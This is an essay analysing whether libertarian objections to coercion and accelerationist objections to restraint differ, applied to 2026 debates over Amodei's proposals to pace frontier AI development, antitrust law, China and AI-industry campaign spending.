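| Proposal | Anti-coercion objection | Anti-restraint objection |
|---|---|---|
| One company slows down | Does not apply | Applies |
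| Companies agree to slow down | Does not apply to the agreement, but applies to a law that forbids it | Applies more strongly, since fewer rivals are left to make up for the delay |
| A law sets a speed limit | Applies | Applies |

The speed limit in Part 2 is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve its future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 March that would double its researchers' output. Under a 90-day wait, they would have to keep working with the old model until 30 May instead of switching that day. This would delay the next model, which would then have its own waiting period.

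The waiting period covers only the use of a model to build other models, so a hospital would not have to wait to use a new one. This makes it easier for an accelerationist to accept than a ban on release, although it is still intended to slow all later development, and would do so.

Amodei would also let the government block the release, or even the training, of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He wants a well-defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) explains that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports the power but doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgements, because so little is known about how to measure these risks. For a libertarian this is the worst part of the plan, because it gives an official discretion over one company's model, unlike a waiting period,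 which is a fixed rule that applies to everyone. Hegseth had already shown how an official might use such discretion.

Lifland and his colleagues estimated how long each measure would delay frontier development. They also modelled a 14-day waiting period, because Anthropic has agreed to try one as an experiment.

| Measure | Who decides | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | Anthropic | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
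| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | Anthropic | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | Congress, if it acts | About 2 months, and 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the one for pretraining is slightly too low. But that estimate is still far less than six weeks, because Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime. By Carlsmith's method, a delay of two and a half days is worth it to people now alive if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.005 percentage points, or 1 in 20,000. Customers may still wait six weeks for that particular model, so the objection that delay causes deaths still applies, though it is much weaker. It is a far stronger objection to the proposed law than to anything Anthropic has done by itself.

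Some proposals fall between voluntary and compulsory restraint. Before Amodei's first essay, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta telling them to pause or face action in the Senate, according to TechSpot's *Bernie Sanders tells OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta to pause AI development*. A company that paused because it believed him would be acting only partly voluntarily. The threat was weak, though, because one senator can't pass a law and the White House was hostile to slowing development.

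Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises an objection that neither libertarians nor accelerationists make. He agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf's objection would disappear if the same limits became compulsory, whereas the anti-coercion objection is to compulsion itself.

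### Sacks tells the companies to go ahead

The most detailed reply from the administration's side came within a day from David Sacks, who had been the White House's AI and crypto czar until March and now chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his answer that the two companies were the frontier and should go ahead with a slowdown. If they did not want superintelligence, he said, the easiest course was "for you to agree not to build it".

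He then listed what they should stop asking for. Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026), an editorial that agreed with him, quotes the post at length. The companies should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". They should not ask for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", or for an approval process that would take the place of product liability. His reasoning runs roughly like this:

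1. The leading companies can already slow down whenever they like.
2. If their products enable a truly damaging cyberattack, they face enormous product-liability claims.
3. Customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably.
4. After the Hugging Face incident, it is therefore good business to "trade some raw power for reliability and predictability".
5. So the companies need no help from the state to do it, and deserve no special credit.

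The fourth step is the weakest, because liability can't make a company careful enough about a disaster it could never pay for. Liability works better against roughly the danger that Amodei described in September. A company worth $1 trillion could in principle pay for $300 billion of damage from a botnet, so it has good reason to prevent one, as long as the victims can prove whose agents were responsible.

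Still, critics of Sacks have taken the point about liability seriously. Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* is scathing about Sacks but calls liability a key issue, because big technology companies have spent 25 years leaving other people to bear the costs of what they do. Constantin notes that from 9 December the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person will not have to prove that the maker was careless.

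Amodei answered in Part 2, in passages that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He says that regulation should not weaken existing liability, and that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued. He wants both regulation and liability, and disagrees with people who think liability alone is enough. This removes one of Sacks's complaints, because the approval process that Amodei now proposes would not supersede product liability, though Sacks can still object to the process for other reasons.

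### Whether Sacks objects to coercion

Taken alone, Sacks's post meets the test for an anti-coercion objection. He attacks the waiver and the approval process, but tells the same companies to go ahead with a slowdown that involves neither.

His earlier attacks on Anthropic mostly fit an objection to compulsion alone. The regulatory capture charge of October 2025 was about lobbying for laws. In August 2026 he accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the offices that license American drivers (Fortune, 2026), which was also a complaint about officials and permits. His warning in January that America could lose the AI race because of pessimism, which Fortune (2026) also covered, is harder to fit because pessimism is not a law. Someone who objected only to compulsion might regret a gloomy national mood but would have no complaint against it.

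Two days after Amodei's essay, Sacks gave Bloomberg an interview that complicates his position. According to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview, he said the companies had a basic obligation to make safe products and seemed to be bargaining with it. He opposed an industry-wide slowdown but was willing to accept some narrow regulation. He thought transparency and auditing standards were a good idea if the auditors were truly independent. (In his post he had questioned whether METR was.) He also said AI companies should be liable for what their models do, agreeing with Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission who enforced antitrust law and is not a libertarian.

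Sacks therefore accepts mandatory audits but opposes voluntary restraint when companies agree on it together. Neither the libertarian nor the accelerationist objection produces that combination. His position is probably closest to a belief in competition, in which each company should make its own decisions, answer for the damage it does, and stay out of agreements with its rivals. Many free-market economists hold this respectable view, but it depends on laws that limit what companies may agree to.

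He told Anthropic and OpenAI that they could "agree" not to build superintelligence. There is no contradiction if he meant that each company should decide for itself, but if he meant the word literally, he was recommending the sort of pact that he called a cartel a few lines later.

He may not have expected anyone to take up the offer. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he suggests that fears of AI harming people are overblown and says "I think this is becoming a panic". A person can believe that and still hold the libertarian view that companies should be free to stop. The Free Beacon's editorial is less consistent. Its editors, at least, meant "go ahead and stop" as a taunt, since they begin by endorsing the advice to "stop already" and end by hoping that technology leaders will "shut up and code".

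### Antitrust and an agreement to slow

The Sherman Act of 1890 makes it a crime for competitors to conspire to restrain trade. Individuals can go to prison for up to 10 years, and a customer who wins a private suit can collect three times the damages. A good motive helps very little, as a 1978 Supreme Court case shows. Professional engineers defended their rule against competing on price by arguing that price competition would produce unsafe buildings, but the Court held that the Act leaves no room for a defence that competition itself is harmful. AI developers who agreed to slow their work would be relying on much the same defence, which is presumably why Amodei described some forms of coordination as "legally challenging".

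Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported on 20 September that four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI. The complaint is based on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

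American courts distinguish between rivals who agree on a decision and rivals who reach the same decision separately. Anthropic's six-week delay therefore looks legally safe, and OpenAI could read about it and independently decide to do the same. But the companies may not promise one another to wait, even though such a promise would make waiting much less risky, because each would know that the others were not using the time to overtake it.

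For a strict libertarian, the compulsion here comes from the antitrust law. *Antitrust: The Case for Repeal*, by the economist Dominick Armentano, argues for repealing all American antitrust laws. Rothbard reached the same conclusion from property rights, arguing in *Man, Economy, and State* that a cartel does not differ in principle from an ordinary company, since in both cases people pool their property and decide together how to use it. On this view, the four consumers have lost nothing that belonged to them, because they never had a right to a better model by a certain date.

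A company that breaks its own safety framework under California's SB 53 faces a penalty of at most $1 million per violation and no prison time. Critics who call SB 53 an intolerable imposition but want prosecutors to break up an agreement among companies to slow development are defending much heavier compulsion than SB 53 imposes.

Rothbard also expected cartels to fall apart, because each member gains by cheating. An agreement to pace development is especially vulnerable to cheating, since a company that secretly kept training might gain a decisive lead. Amodei's evaluators partly address this problem. He calls them the key step for verifying any commitment to pace, and compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Each company could also deposit, say, $5 billion with a third party and forfeit it if the evaluators caught it cheating. Under current law, a court probably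 could not enforce such an agreement between competitors, while a libertarian court would enforce it like any other contract.

#### The reply that a waiver is a privilege

A libertarian could accept all this and still oppose the waiver, because it frees only the companies that get one, whereas repealing the law would free everyone. Under the waiver, four of the most valuable technology companies in the world could agree to hold back their best products, while ten bakers who agreed to close early would still risk prosecution. Governments have often granted exemptions to favoured businesses, and libertarians have usually opposed them.

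This argument has some merit, but it shows less than it seems to. If a government unjustly jails ten people and then pardons one, the pardon is unfair and the other nine have every reason to be angry. But they are angry because they are still in jail, and jailing the tenth again would help none of them. On Rothbard's principles, a waiver reduces coercion, even if unevenly, because the state stops threatening someone who has not violated anyone's person or property.

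The reply is stronger on what a waiver does to the companies that hold it. An official who can withdraw the waiver can pressure every company that relies on it, and the Pentagon dispute suggests that some officials would do so. A company that had signed a pacing agreement could face prosecution over that agreement as soon as it refused a contract term. A waiver could also come with a law that stops outsiders from training frontier models. The pact would then bind people who never signed it, making it the state-backed cartel that Sacks had in mind.

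Congress could avoid most of this with a statute that exempted only agreements about safety and pace, covered developers of any size, and gave officials no power to choose who benefits. Developers outside the agreements would remain free to compete. The only objection I can see a strict libertarian still having is that the exemption should be wider.

Someone who believes in competition would still object to an agreement among all the leading companies to slow down. So would an accelerationist, who has a particular reason to like antitrust law here, because a free market is less able to undo such an agreement than either of the other two ways to slow down. Andreessen's manifesto lists cartels as an enemy, so he could consistently welcome the consumers' lawsuit. But he would then be asking a court to stop companies from doing as they chose with their own models.

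### The argument from China

Many who rejected slowing frontier development said the danger was exaggerated or pointed to China. Neither objection is a claim that restraint is wrong in itself.

President Trump mostly denied the danger. *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026) describes him as dismissing concerns about AI as fearmongering. On 14 September he telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who took the call on stage at an event. According to 凤凰网, Trump told him that the push for a slowdown was politically motivated, and Huang also played down the risks. If they are right about the risks, a slowdown is foolish because it has drawbacks and no benefits. That would be a prudential objection, so evidence of danger ought to weaken it. The White House has since shifted somewhat. Amodei credits it with steps towards an incident-reporting hotline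 with China and says that an accord on superintelligence bearing its name advocated measures similar to his embedded evaluators.

The Free Beacon made the case about China most bluntly, writing that the global pacing Amodei wants "would mean ceding the American edge in AI development". That depends on whether China slows down too. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and halves its speed. If China continues at full speed, it catches up in 18 months. If China also halves its speed, it stays behind and takes 18 months instead of nine to reach America's current position. The Free Beacon's claim therefore assumes that China would refuse to slow down or would cheat. This is a reasonable fear about enforcement, and Amodei lists verification among the challenges.

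The editors also borrowed a comparison from John Podhoretz, the editor of *Commentary*. In October 1945 the physicist Robert Oppenheimer told President Truman that he felt he had blood on his hands and wanted atomic energy under international control. Truman later called him a crybaby. But in June 1946 Truman's own government proposed international control of atomic energy to the United Nations, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. This history gives reason to doubt that a rival will agree to such a proposal, but little support for dismissing anyone who makes one as a crybaby.

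The strength of Catalini's objection, which asks why China would wait, also depends on which slowdown it targets. It is a serious objection to a legal speed limit on American companies alone, but a very weak one to what Anthropic has actually done. In a passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On Lifland's figures, Anthropic's pretraining delay uses up two or three days of that lead, or at most about 1.6 per cent. A 60 to 90-day waiting period that bound only American companies could use up 3.5 to 5 months, or 29 to 83 per cent.

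Anthropic objected that pausing alone would achieve little. It said a pause by one lab would change who was in front but "would not create the wider deliberative process that is currently missing" (quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). It is hard to meet both this objection and the one about China, because a slowdown small enough to avoid losing ground to China is probably too small to improve safety much.

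The people who want to slow down mostly share the concern that authoritarian states could build AI first. Amodei gives it as a reason not to pause. He wants to maintain export controls, which keep advanced chips from China, and supports three bills to tighten them. If the bills lengthened the American lead by two months, that would offset a good part of the delay from a waiting period.

Lifland's group goes much further than Amodei, but it also takes competition with China into account. It would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown by both countries. It would resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. The group puts so much weight on a deal because it thinks making the risk very small requires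 many years of slowdown, far more than any American lead would allow.

Proof that China was keeping to the same limits should matter to both Lifland and the Free Beacon, though they disagree about almost everything. That proof would not satisfy someone who believes that any deceleration is a form of murder, because patients in both countries would still die waiting for treatments.

### Rao's accelerationist case for pacing

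Venkatesh Rao argued in 2026 that accelerationists should support pacing, and summed up his case in the tagline that slow AI is smooth and smooth AI is fast. It adapts a saying from military training, where recruits learn that a soldier who hurries a reload fumbles it and takes longer than one who is careful.

An argument of this kind can work with modest numbers. Suppose that unpaced development would take five years to produce the AI that accelerationists want, but has a 30 per cent chance of causing an accident on the way, after which governments shut the field down for ten years. The expected wait is eight years. If pacing adds a year to the work but lowers the chance of such an accident to 5 per cent, the expected wait falls to six and a half years. In this example, pacing shortens the expected wait if it lowers the risk by more than 10 percentage points. A smaller reduction would be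 enough if an accident could end the project permanently.

An accelerationist can dispute the numbers, particularly whether going faster makes a shutdown more likely. Each side can cite nuclear power as a precedent. Andreessen blames bad ideas for stopping it. Rao's readers might reply that Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did more than any philosopher to popularize those ideas, and that the industry would have built more reactors if it had built the early ones more carefully. Both explanations are probably partly true.

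The example shows that someone can want AI sooner without rejecting restraint. Amodei is close to being an example himself. He says he joined the field because he thought AI would be the best way to speed up medical research, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He asks for some delay despite this direct experience of the harm delay can do.

Rao's argument will not persuade someone who objects to slowing as such. Whether it should persuade Verdon and Bayeslord, who want people to help the adaptive process go faster, depends on what they mean by "faster". If they want the highest speed at every moment, then pacing is wrong even when it gets us there earlier, and their position starts to look like that of a driver who refuses to brake for bends. If they want to arrive as soon as possible, they should be willing to consider Rao's case and check its numbers.

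An accelerationist who becomes convinced that pacing gets better AI sooner may end up further from libertarians than before. If that is right, pacing works whether companies choose it or Congress orders it, and an order may well be more reliable because no company can drop out. The accelerationist could then support Amodei's waiting period for the sake of speed, while a strict libertarian who thought pacing was an excellent idea would still vote against the bill.

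## Why the two objections are treated as one

Libertarians and accelerationists usually oppose the same bills, and people who only see them on the same side have little reason to ask whether they object to the same thing. The two groups might disagree about a legal speed limit on AI, but such disagreements are rare.

### A common opponent and a common vocabulary

Effective accelerationism makes alliances easy because it requires little of its supporters. The Independent called it a deliberately fragmented philosophy whose supporters see no need to agree on every point, and added: "Far more important is what they are against." They are against "doomers", people who expect AI to destroy humanity. A libertarian fighting a bill that doomers support is therefore an ally, whatever his reasons.

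Libertarians have also drifted towards arguments that accelerationists use. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote in his May 2026 Hyperdimensional essay *Before Leviathan Wakes* that libertarians who fear a state takeover of AI "have mostly defaulted to denying that the catastrophic risks exist". Denial is tempting because a libertarian who denies the risks doesn't need a theory of when imposing a risk on someone violates their rights.

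A libertarian who denies the risk also gives people a practical reason not to be cautious voluntarily, and to most listeners he will sound just like an accelerationist.

The vocabulary also makes the two objections harder to tell apart. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* uses Thierer's phrase "permissionless innovation". "Permissionless" is quite exact, because only someone with the authority to refuse can give permission, but "innovation" alone is much vaguer. In July 2026 a spokesperson for Leading the Future, the AI industry's largest election fund, told Axios that it was building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions" (*Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*). A ban on a new model and a company's decision to shelve one both hold back innovation, so readers can't tell from "pro-innovation" which of them the speaker objects to.

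People also use "libertarian" loosely. Exasperated Alien's *Tech-authoritarian gaslighting*, a hostile essay about the Pentagon dispute, complains that Andreessen, Sacks, Neil Chilson and others still call themselves libertarian, when the technology right is libertarian at most "in its preferred policy outputs". This is unfair to Chilson, who joined Thierer in June in criticising the government's intervention after the takedown of an Anthropic model. But the remark about outputs describes a real possibility, because someone who wants fewer laws only to speed up AI will vote like a libertarian except on laws that would themselves speed it up.

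### One campaign fund

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Axios described its backers as "pushing rapid AI development and lighter regulation", which combines an accelerationist aim with a libertarian one. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws.

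By late November 2026 it had raised $80.8 million and spent $37.3 million on 50 races, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of an online tracker of election spending. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them. These four people supplied about 93 per cent of the money. The network told NOTUS, a news outlet, that it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 alone, but that total includes money raised by nonprofit groups, at least one of which doesn't have to disclose its donors. Stan reports that it had just over $20 million left after the November election.

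These donors don't obviously share an objection. Andreessen wrote that any deceleration of AI will cost lives. Brockman, by the end of November 2026, wanted AI labs to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets. He may have changed his mind since his donation in September 2025, and Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reported that he had no plans to give another $25 million. But he may also have held this view when he donated, because a campaign about laws can have donors who disagree about limits that companies choose for themselves.

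The largest donors are technology investors and executives, not libertarian institutes. In *Failing the Future*, a sympathetic critique of accelerationist strategy, Anton Leicht calls the network a key accelerationist political vehicle and says the main accelerationist request "has long been to take the hands off". That request sounds libertarian, even though the money behind it is largely accelerationist.

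Some free-market writers reject even the national rulebook that Leading the Future is campaigning for. The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* calls federal preemption followed by federal regulation "a cure worse than the disease". It describes the state laws as confusing but defends the states' freedom to experiment, arguing that no central authority can foresee the risks of a new technology better than millions of people acting in a market.

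Elections don't capture such differences, because voters choose a candidate without giving their reasons. In the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leicht had warned in the spring that a fight between two such camps "condenses what is fundamentally not a single issue into a binary for-or-against".

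Some accounts of the money combine even the two rival networks. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies and their leaders to political groups before the midterms. That total includes both Anthropic's money for stricter rules and Andreessen's money against them. It fairly measures how much the industry spends on politics, but it does not show which policies the industry wants.

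The networks also became less visible as the election approached. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found that the two networks had put $50.7 million into the primaries, but that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Observers Sledge interviewed thought the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become.

### A single line from fast to safe

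Journalists need a quick way to explain who disagrees with whom, so most of them describe two opposing sides or a single spectrum. In early 2024, Prospect described two rival schools of thought at OpenAI, accelerationists and doomers. Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026) put the industry's leaders at "different points along this continuum". It placed people who want to expand AI's capabilities as fast as possible, "unencumbered by overhyped safety concerns or government meddling", at the accelerationist end. That description combines two separate objections, because a company can have safety concerns of its own without any government interference. Vox also defined mainstream accelerationism as extreme optimism about AI's effects on society combined with "libertarian attitudes toward government regulation". In June, Fortune (2026) wrote of "both sides of the AI world" and sorted the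 campaign money into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety".

A single line from doomers to accelerationists can't show both how cautious people are about AI and how much they support regulating it. For example, a chief executive might refuse to release dangerous models but lobby against every AI law. His caution puts him near the doomers and his lobbying puts him near the accelerationists, so he ends up in the middle, near someone with moderate views on both questions.

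The line may still be accurate enough for a newspaper. If nine out of ten opponents of AI laws also disliked voluntary delays, it would misplace only one in ten. But that tenth would include the people whose reactions are most informative, such as the free-market writers who defended Anthropic's right to keep its limits.

### Answering the wrong objection

People who think there is only one objection often answer the wrong one. After SB 1047 passed the California Assembly in 2024, Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted him as saying that the bill "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". In 2025, his office said that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments".

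The argument that a safety law only codifies what leading companies already do voluntarily is quite a good answer to an accelerationist. If those companies accept the limits and are still advancing quickly, the limits can't be ruinous. But a libertarian objects to forcing companies to test their models, not to the testing itself, and anyone who calls the testing voluntary concedes that companies didn't have to do it. Similarly, a woman who gives a tenth of her income to charity may reasonably object to a law that would fine her for stopping, even if it only requires what she already does.

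Wiener was addressing the public rather than a particular libertarian, so he wasn't failing to listen, but his argument is still weak here. The 2025 statement also contained the start of a better answer, that SB 53 would create a level playing field and more accountability. This is a reason for compulsion, though a libertarian may not accept it. The best reply would also argue that careless developers impose risks on people who never agreed to them, which is the point Nozick was prepared to concede.

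A related mistake is to assume that anyone who opposes a bill opposes all regulation. In Hyperdimensional's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, Ball complained that Mowshowitz had made this assumption about him in an argument about SB 1047. Ball had written in favour of reporting requirements for frontier models and mandatory safety standards for models used in specific industries.

Critics of voluntary limits can make the opposite error of talking as if a company that limits itself has taken away someone else's freedom. Palmer Luckey came close to this when he defended the Pentagon. Exasperated Alien quotes him asking, "Should our military be regulated by our elected leaders, or corporate executives?" He was talking about terms of use, not a scaling policy, and he had in mind a people's freedom to govern itself. But "regulated" is the wrong word for what Anthropic did, because a regulator can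 punish those who disobey and Anthropic could only decline to sell.

The same mistake is easy to make about a safety framework. If Anthropic's policy delays a model, a hospital may be justified in complaining about the wait, but if it says that Anthropic has restricted its liberty, it is claiming a right to the model. Sacks avoided this mistake when he told the companies to go ahead and slow down, because he treated their pace as theirs to decide.

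Luckey's side could reply that a company can control people without any law if they depend on what it owns. Nozick accepted a version of this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, where he says the owner of the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes. But he contrasts him with a medical researcher who invents a treatment and will sell it only on his own terms. The researcher leaves other people no worse off than if he had never invented it. A model that a developer withholds is like the treatment, at least while other companies are free to train their own. A developer that bought up most of the world's AI chips would be much more like the owner of the water hole.

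### Toner's alternative: dynamism and stasis

Helen Toner's *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025) suggests a different way to sort the debate. Toner was on OpenAI's board when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, and critics have often called her an enemy of technology. She thinks that label is wrong for most people in AI safety, who in her experience adopt new gadgets early and are comfortable with long-shot bets. She found a better account of what annoys their critics in Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*, which Thierer had recommended.

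Postrel contrasts dynamism, "a world of constant creation, discovery, and competition", with stasis, a regulated and engineered world that values stability and control. Dynamism still needs rules. Good ones, in Postrel's account, do five things:

1. They let people act on their own knowledge.
2. They apply to simple, generic units that people can combine in many ways.
3. They allow commitments that others can understand, believe and enforce.
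4. They protect criticism, competition and feedback.
5. They provide a framework within which people can set up competing systems of more detailed rules.

Toner thinks transparency fits the first, third and fourth of these, and that outside auditing fits the third and fifth. She counts several ideas popular in AI safety as stasist, including licences for training frontier models, keeping dangerous technology in few hands, and the assumption that the world would be safer with fewer leading AI projects, perhaps only one.

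A good test of that assumption is to compare California's SB 53 with a hypothetical case in which the three leading developers voluntarily merge their frontier research so that they no longer have to race one another.

| | Strict libertarian | Dynamist in Toner's sense |
|---|---|---|
| Three leading developers merge by choice | No objection, because it is a contract | Objects, because fewer independent projects are left |
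| SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework | Objects, because the law compels them | Broadly approves, because outsiders can compare and criticise |

The libertarian and the dynamist disagree about both the law and the merger. The libertarian asks whether anyone was forced, so he can explain why a developer has a grievance against even a useful law. But he has no grounds to object to a private monopoly that nobody was forced into. The dynamist asks how much room people will have to try something else, so she can see the danger in a merger that creates such a monopoly. She may overlook the developer's grievance, though, if the law leaves plenty of room for experiment.

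Neither of them would condemn Anthropic's six-week delay, because it coerced nobody, left every rival free to carry on, and let the people who knew most about the model act on what they knew. Andreessen's complaint about deceleration still applies to the delay, so Toner's distinction can't replace the one between voluntary and compelled restraint. Toner's distinction adds a third objection, to central control from any source, which is close to Verdon and Bayeslord's argument for variety.

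Toner separates her view from effective accelerationism (e/acc) in a footnote. She adds that humans must keep their agency, a condition Postrel doesn't discuss directly. Without it, she says, a concern for dynamism leads naturally to e/acc and its enthusiasm for entropy. The condition means that a busy economy of inventive machines wouldn't count as dynamic if humans were dead or powerless. A dynamist can support some limits on AI, since a catastrophe could end dynamism, but Toner admits that she doesn't have solutions.

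The idea of stasis easily turns back into an idea about government. Law & Liberty's *AI in a Free Society* says that Postrel's book opposes dynamists to "statists", but her word is "stasists". This may have begun as a typing error, but the essay later says that the United States didn't come to lead the digital economy by taking "the statist route". The one-letter change removes private control from the argument, so the argument no longer merges the two objections.

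### The case for treating them as one

Some critics would say these distinctions are too neat to describe the people involved. In *What Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon tells us*, the journalist Max Read found at least three things in that dispute: ordinary competition for government contracts, a political quarrel between two factions of Silicon Valley investors and executives, and an almost religious disagreement about the kind of mind they were building. He concluded that none of the factions fits neatly into electoral or culture-war politics. Effective accelerationism also combines an argument for markets with a duty it derives from physics.

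Mixed motives are a good reason to be careful about labelling people, but a much weaker reason to merge their arguments. A surgeon paid per operation may have mixed motives for recommending one, but we can still ask whether the patient needs it. Similarly, we can ask whether an investor's argument about liberty applies to a voluntary delay, even if we suspect he cares mainly about his shares.

Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* makes a more ambitious case. "Classical liberal" is a name that many moderate libertarians prefer, including Ball. The argument runs roughly as follows:

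1. Classical liberals want the state to leave private industry alone, because they think intervention leads towards tyranny.
2. Leaders of the AI industry say that their technology may create a permanent underclass.
3. Many people in the industry also expect that AI could produce what Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.
4. Leaving the industry alone could therefore lead to the kind of world government that classical liberals fear.
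5. So laissez-faire towards AI amounts to a "top-down project to remake the world".

If this is right, a libertarian who leaves AI developers alone and an accelerationist who encourages them are both helping to build the same thing.

The third step describes what people expect, and the fourth depends on those expectations being correct. Ball replied that he doesn't think a singleton is likely. He compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which changed the world in ways nobody could have predicted and imposed much of that change on people who had no say. Compact added his reply to the article and called it well put. The comparison also shows the problem with the term "top-down", because factory owners changed the world enormously without anybody being in charge of the change. A race between AI companies isn't top-down either, though it could end in a top-down arrangement.

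Even if every step were correct, the argument wouldn't show that the two views are converging. A libertarian who became convinced that unregulated AI would end in a single world ruler would have good reason to want limits on it, but an accelerationist who wanted more intelligence in the universe and didn't mind who ran it would not. The two views would therefore move further apart if both sides accepted Compact's argument, and its author hopes that classical liberals will rethink their view of the state.

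#### Dean Ball's view of the state

Ball is probably the hardest case for the distinction, because he calls himself a libertarian "in most ways that matter for policy" and expects enormous benefits from AI. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, he calls the state "a kind of tragic necessity, something we must merely tolerate". He opposes pauses, bans and nearly all AI regulation. But he wants the state to manage catastrophic risks, by which he means extreme damage from people misusing AI. He argues that national defence is a large part of why we have a state, and that no company could pay for a disaster on that scale.

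He also has a tactical reason. He expects the national security agencies to try to control frontier AI once they understand what it can do, so he thinks people who distrust the state should define its role before it acts. He would put private institutions between the government and the developers.

Ball most fears a state monopoly on advanced AI, because it would be an unprecedented instrument of tyranny and would deprive everyone of the scientific insight and growth that AI could bring. A libertarian could have written the first reason and an accelerationist the second. Ball gives both in the same sentence with no apparent tension, which is strong evidence that one person can hold both views.

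The two reasons are still distinct, because they apply to different cases. If a company kept its best model to itself for a year, Ball could regret the lost benefits, but he couldn't call it state tyranny. If the government forced the company to release the model early, the public would get the benefits sooner, but his fear of state power would still give him grounds to object. His opposition to "pauses" doesn't show what he thinks about the first case, because the word appears in a list of government policies and probably refers to pauses required by law.

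Accelerationists have their own doubts about Ball. When he and Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, called for "appropriate guardrails" in the New York Times, many of his former e/acc allies denounced him on X as a turncoat, according to Compact. Their reaction is weak evidence that the camps are separate. Guardrails imposed by law are compelled restraint, so a strict libertarian could have denounced him too.

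Ball's disagreement with them about the future is better evidence, because it does not involve a law. In an October 2026 lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he urged his audience to reject the industry's assumption that machines will inevitably replace humans as the driving force of society. He said people accept it because it seems inevitable, not because they think it is good. Verdon, who expects intelligence to move beyond biology as it spreads into space, is much more comfortable with that future.

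Ball's reasons for opposing most regulation are also not purely libertarian. He told Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that his big concern was that "we'll lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic". This worry about stasis would apply equally to a bad standard that the companies agreed among themselves.

Ball has led a team at OpenAI called Strategic Futures since June. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) first reported the move. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) says the team wants to work out how to restructure free society so that it preserves "individual rights and agency". Preserving rights is a libertarian aim, but restructuring a whole society sounds much like the kind of project Ball's conservative side distrusts, and a libertarian would want to know whether people could refuse to take part.
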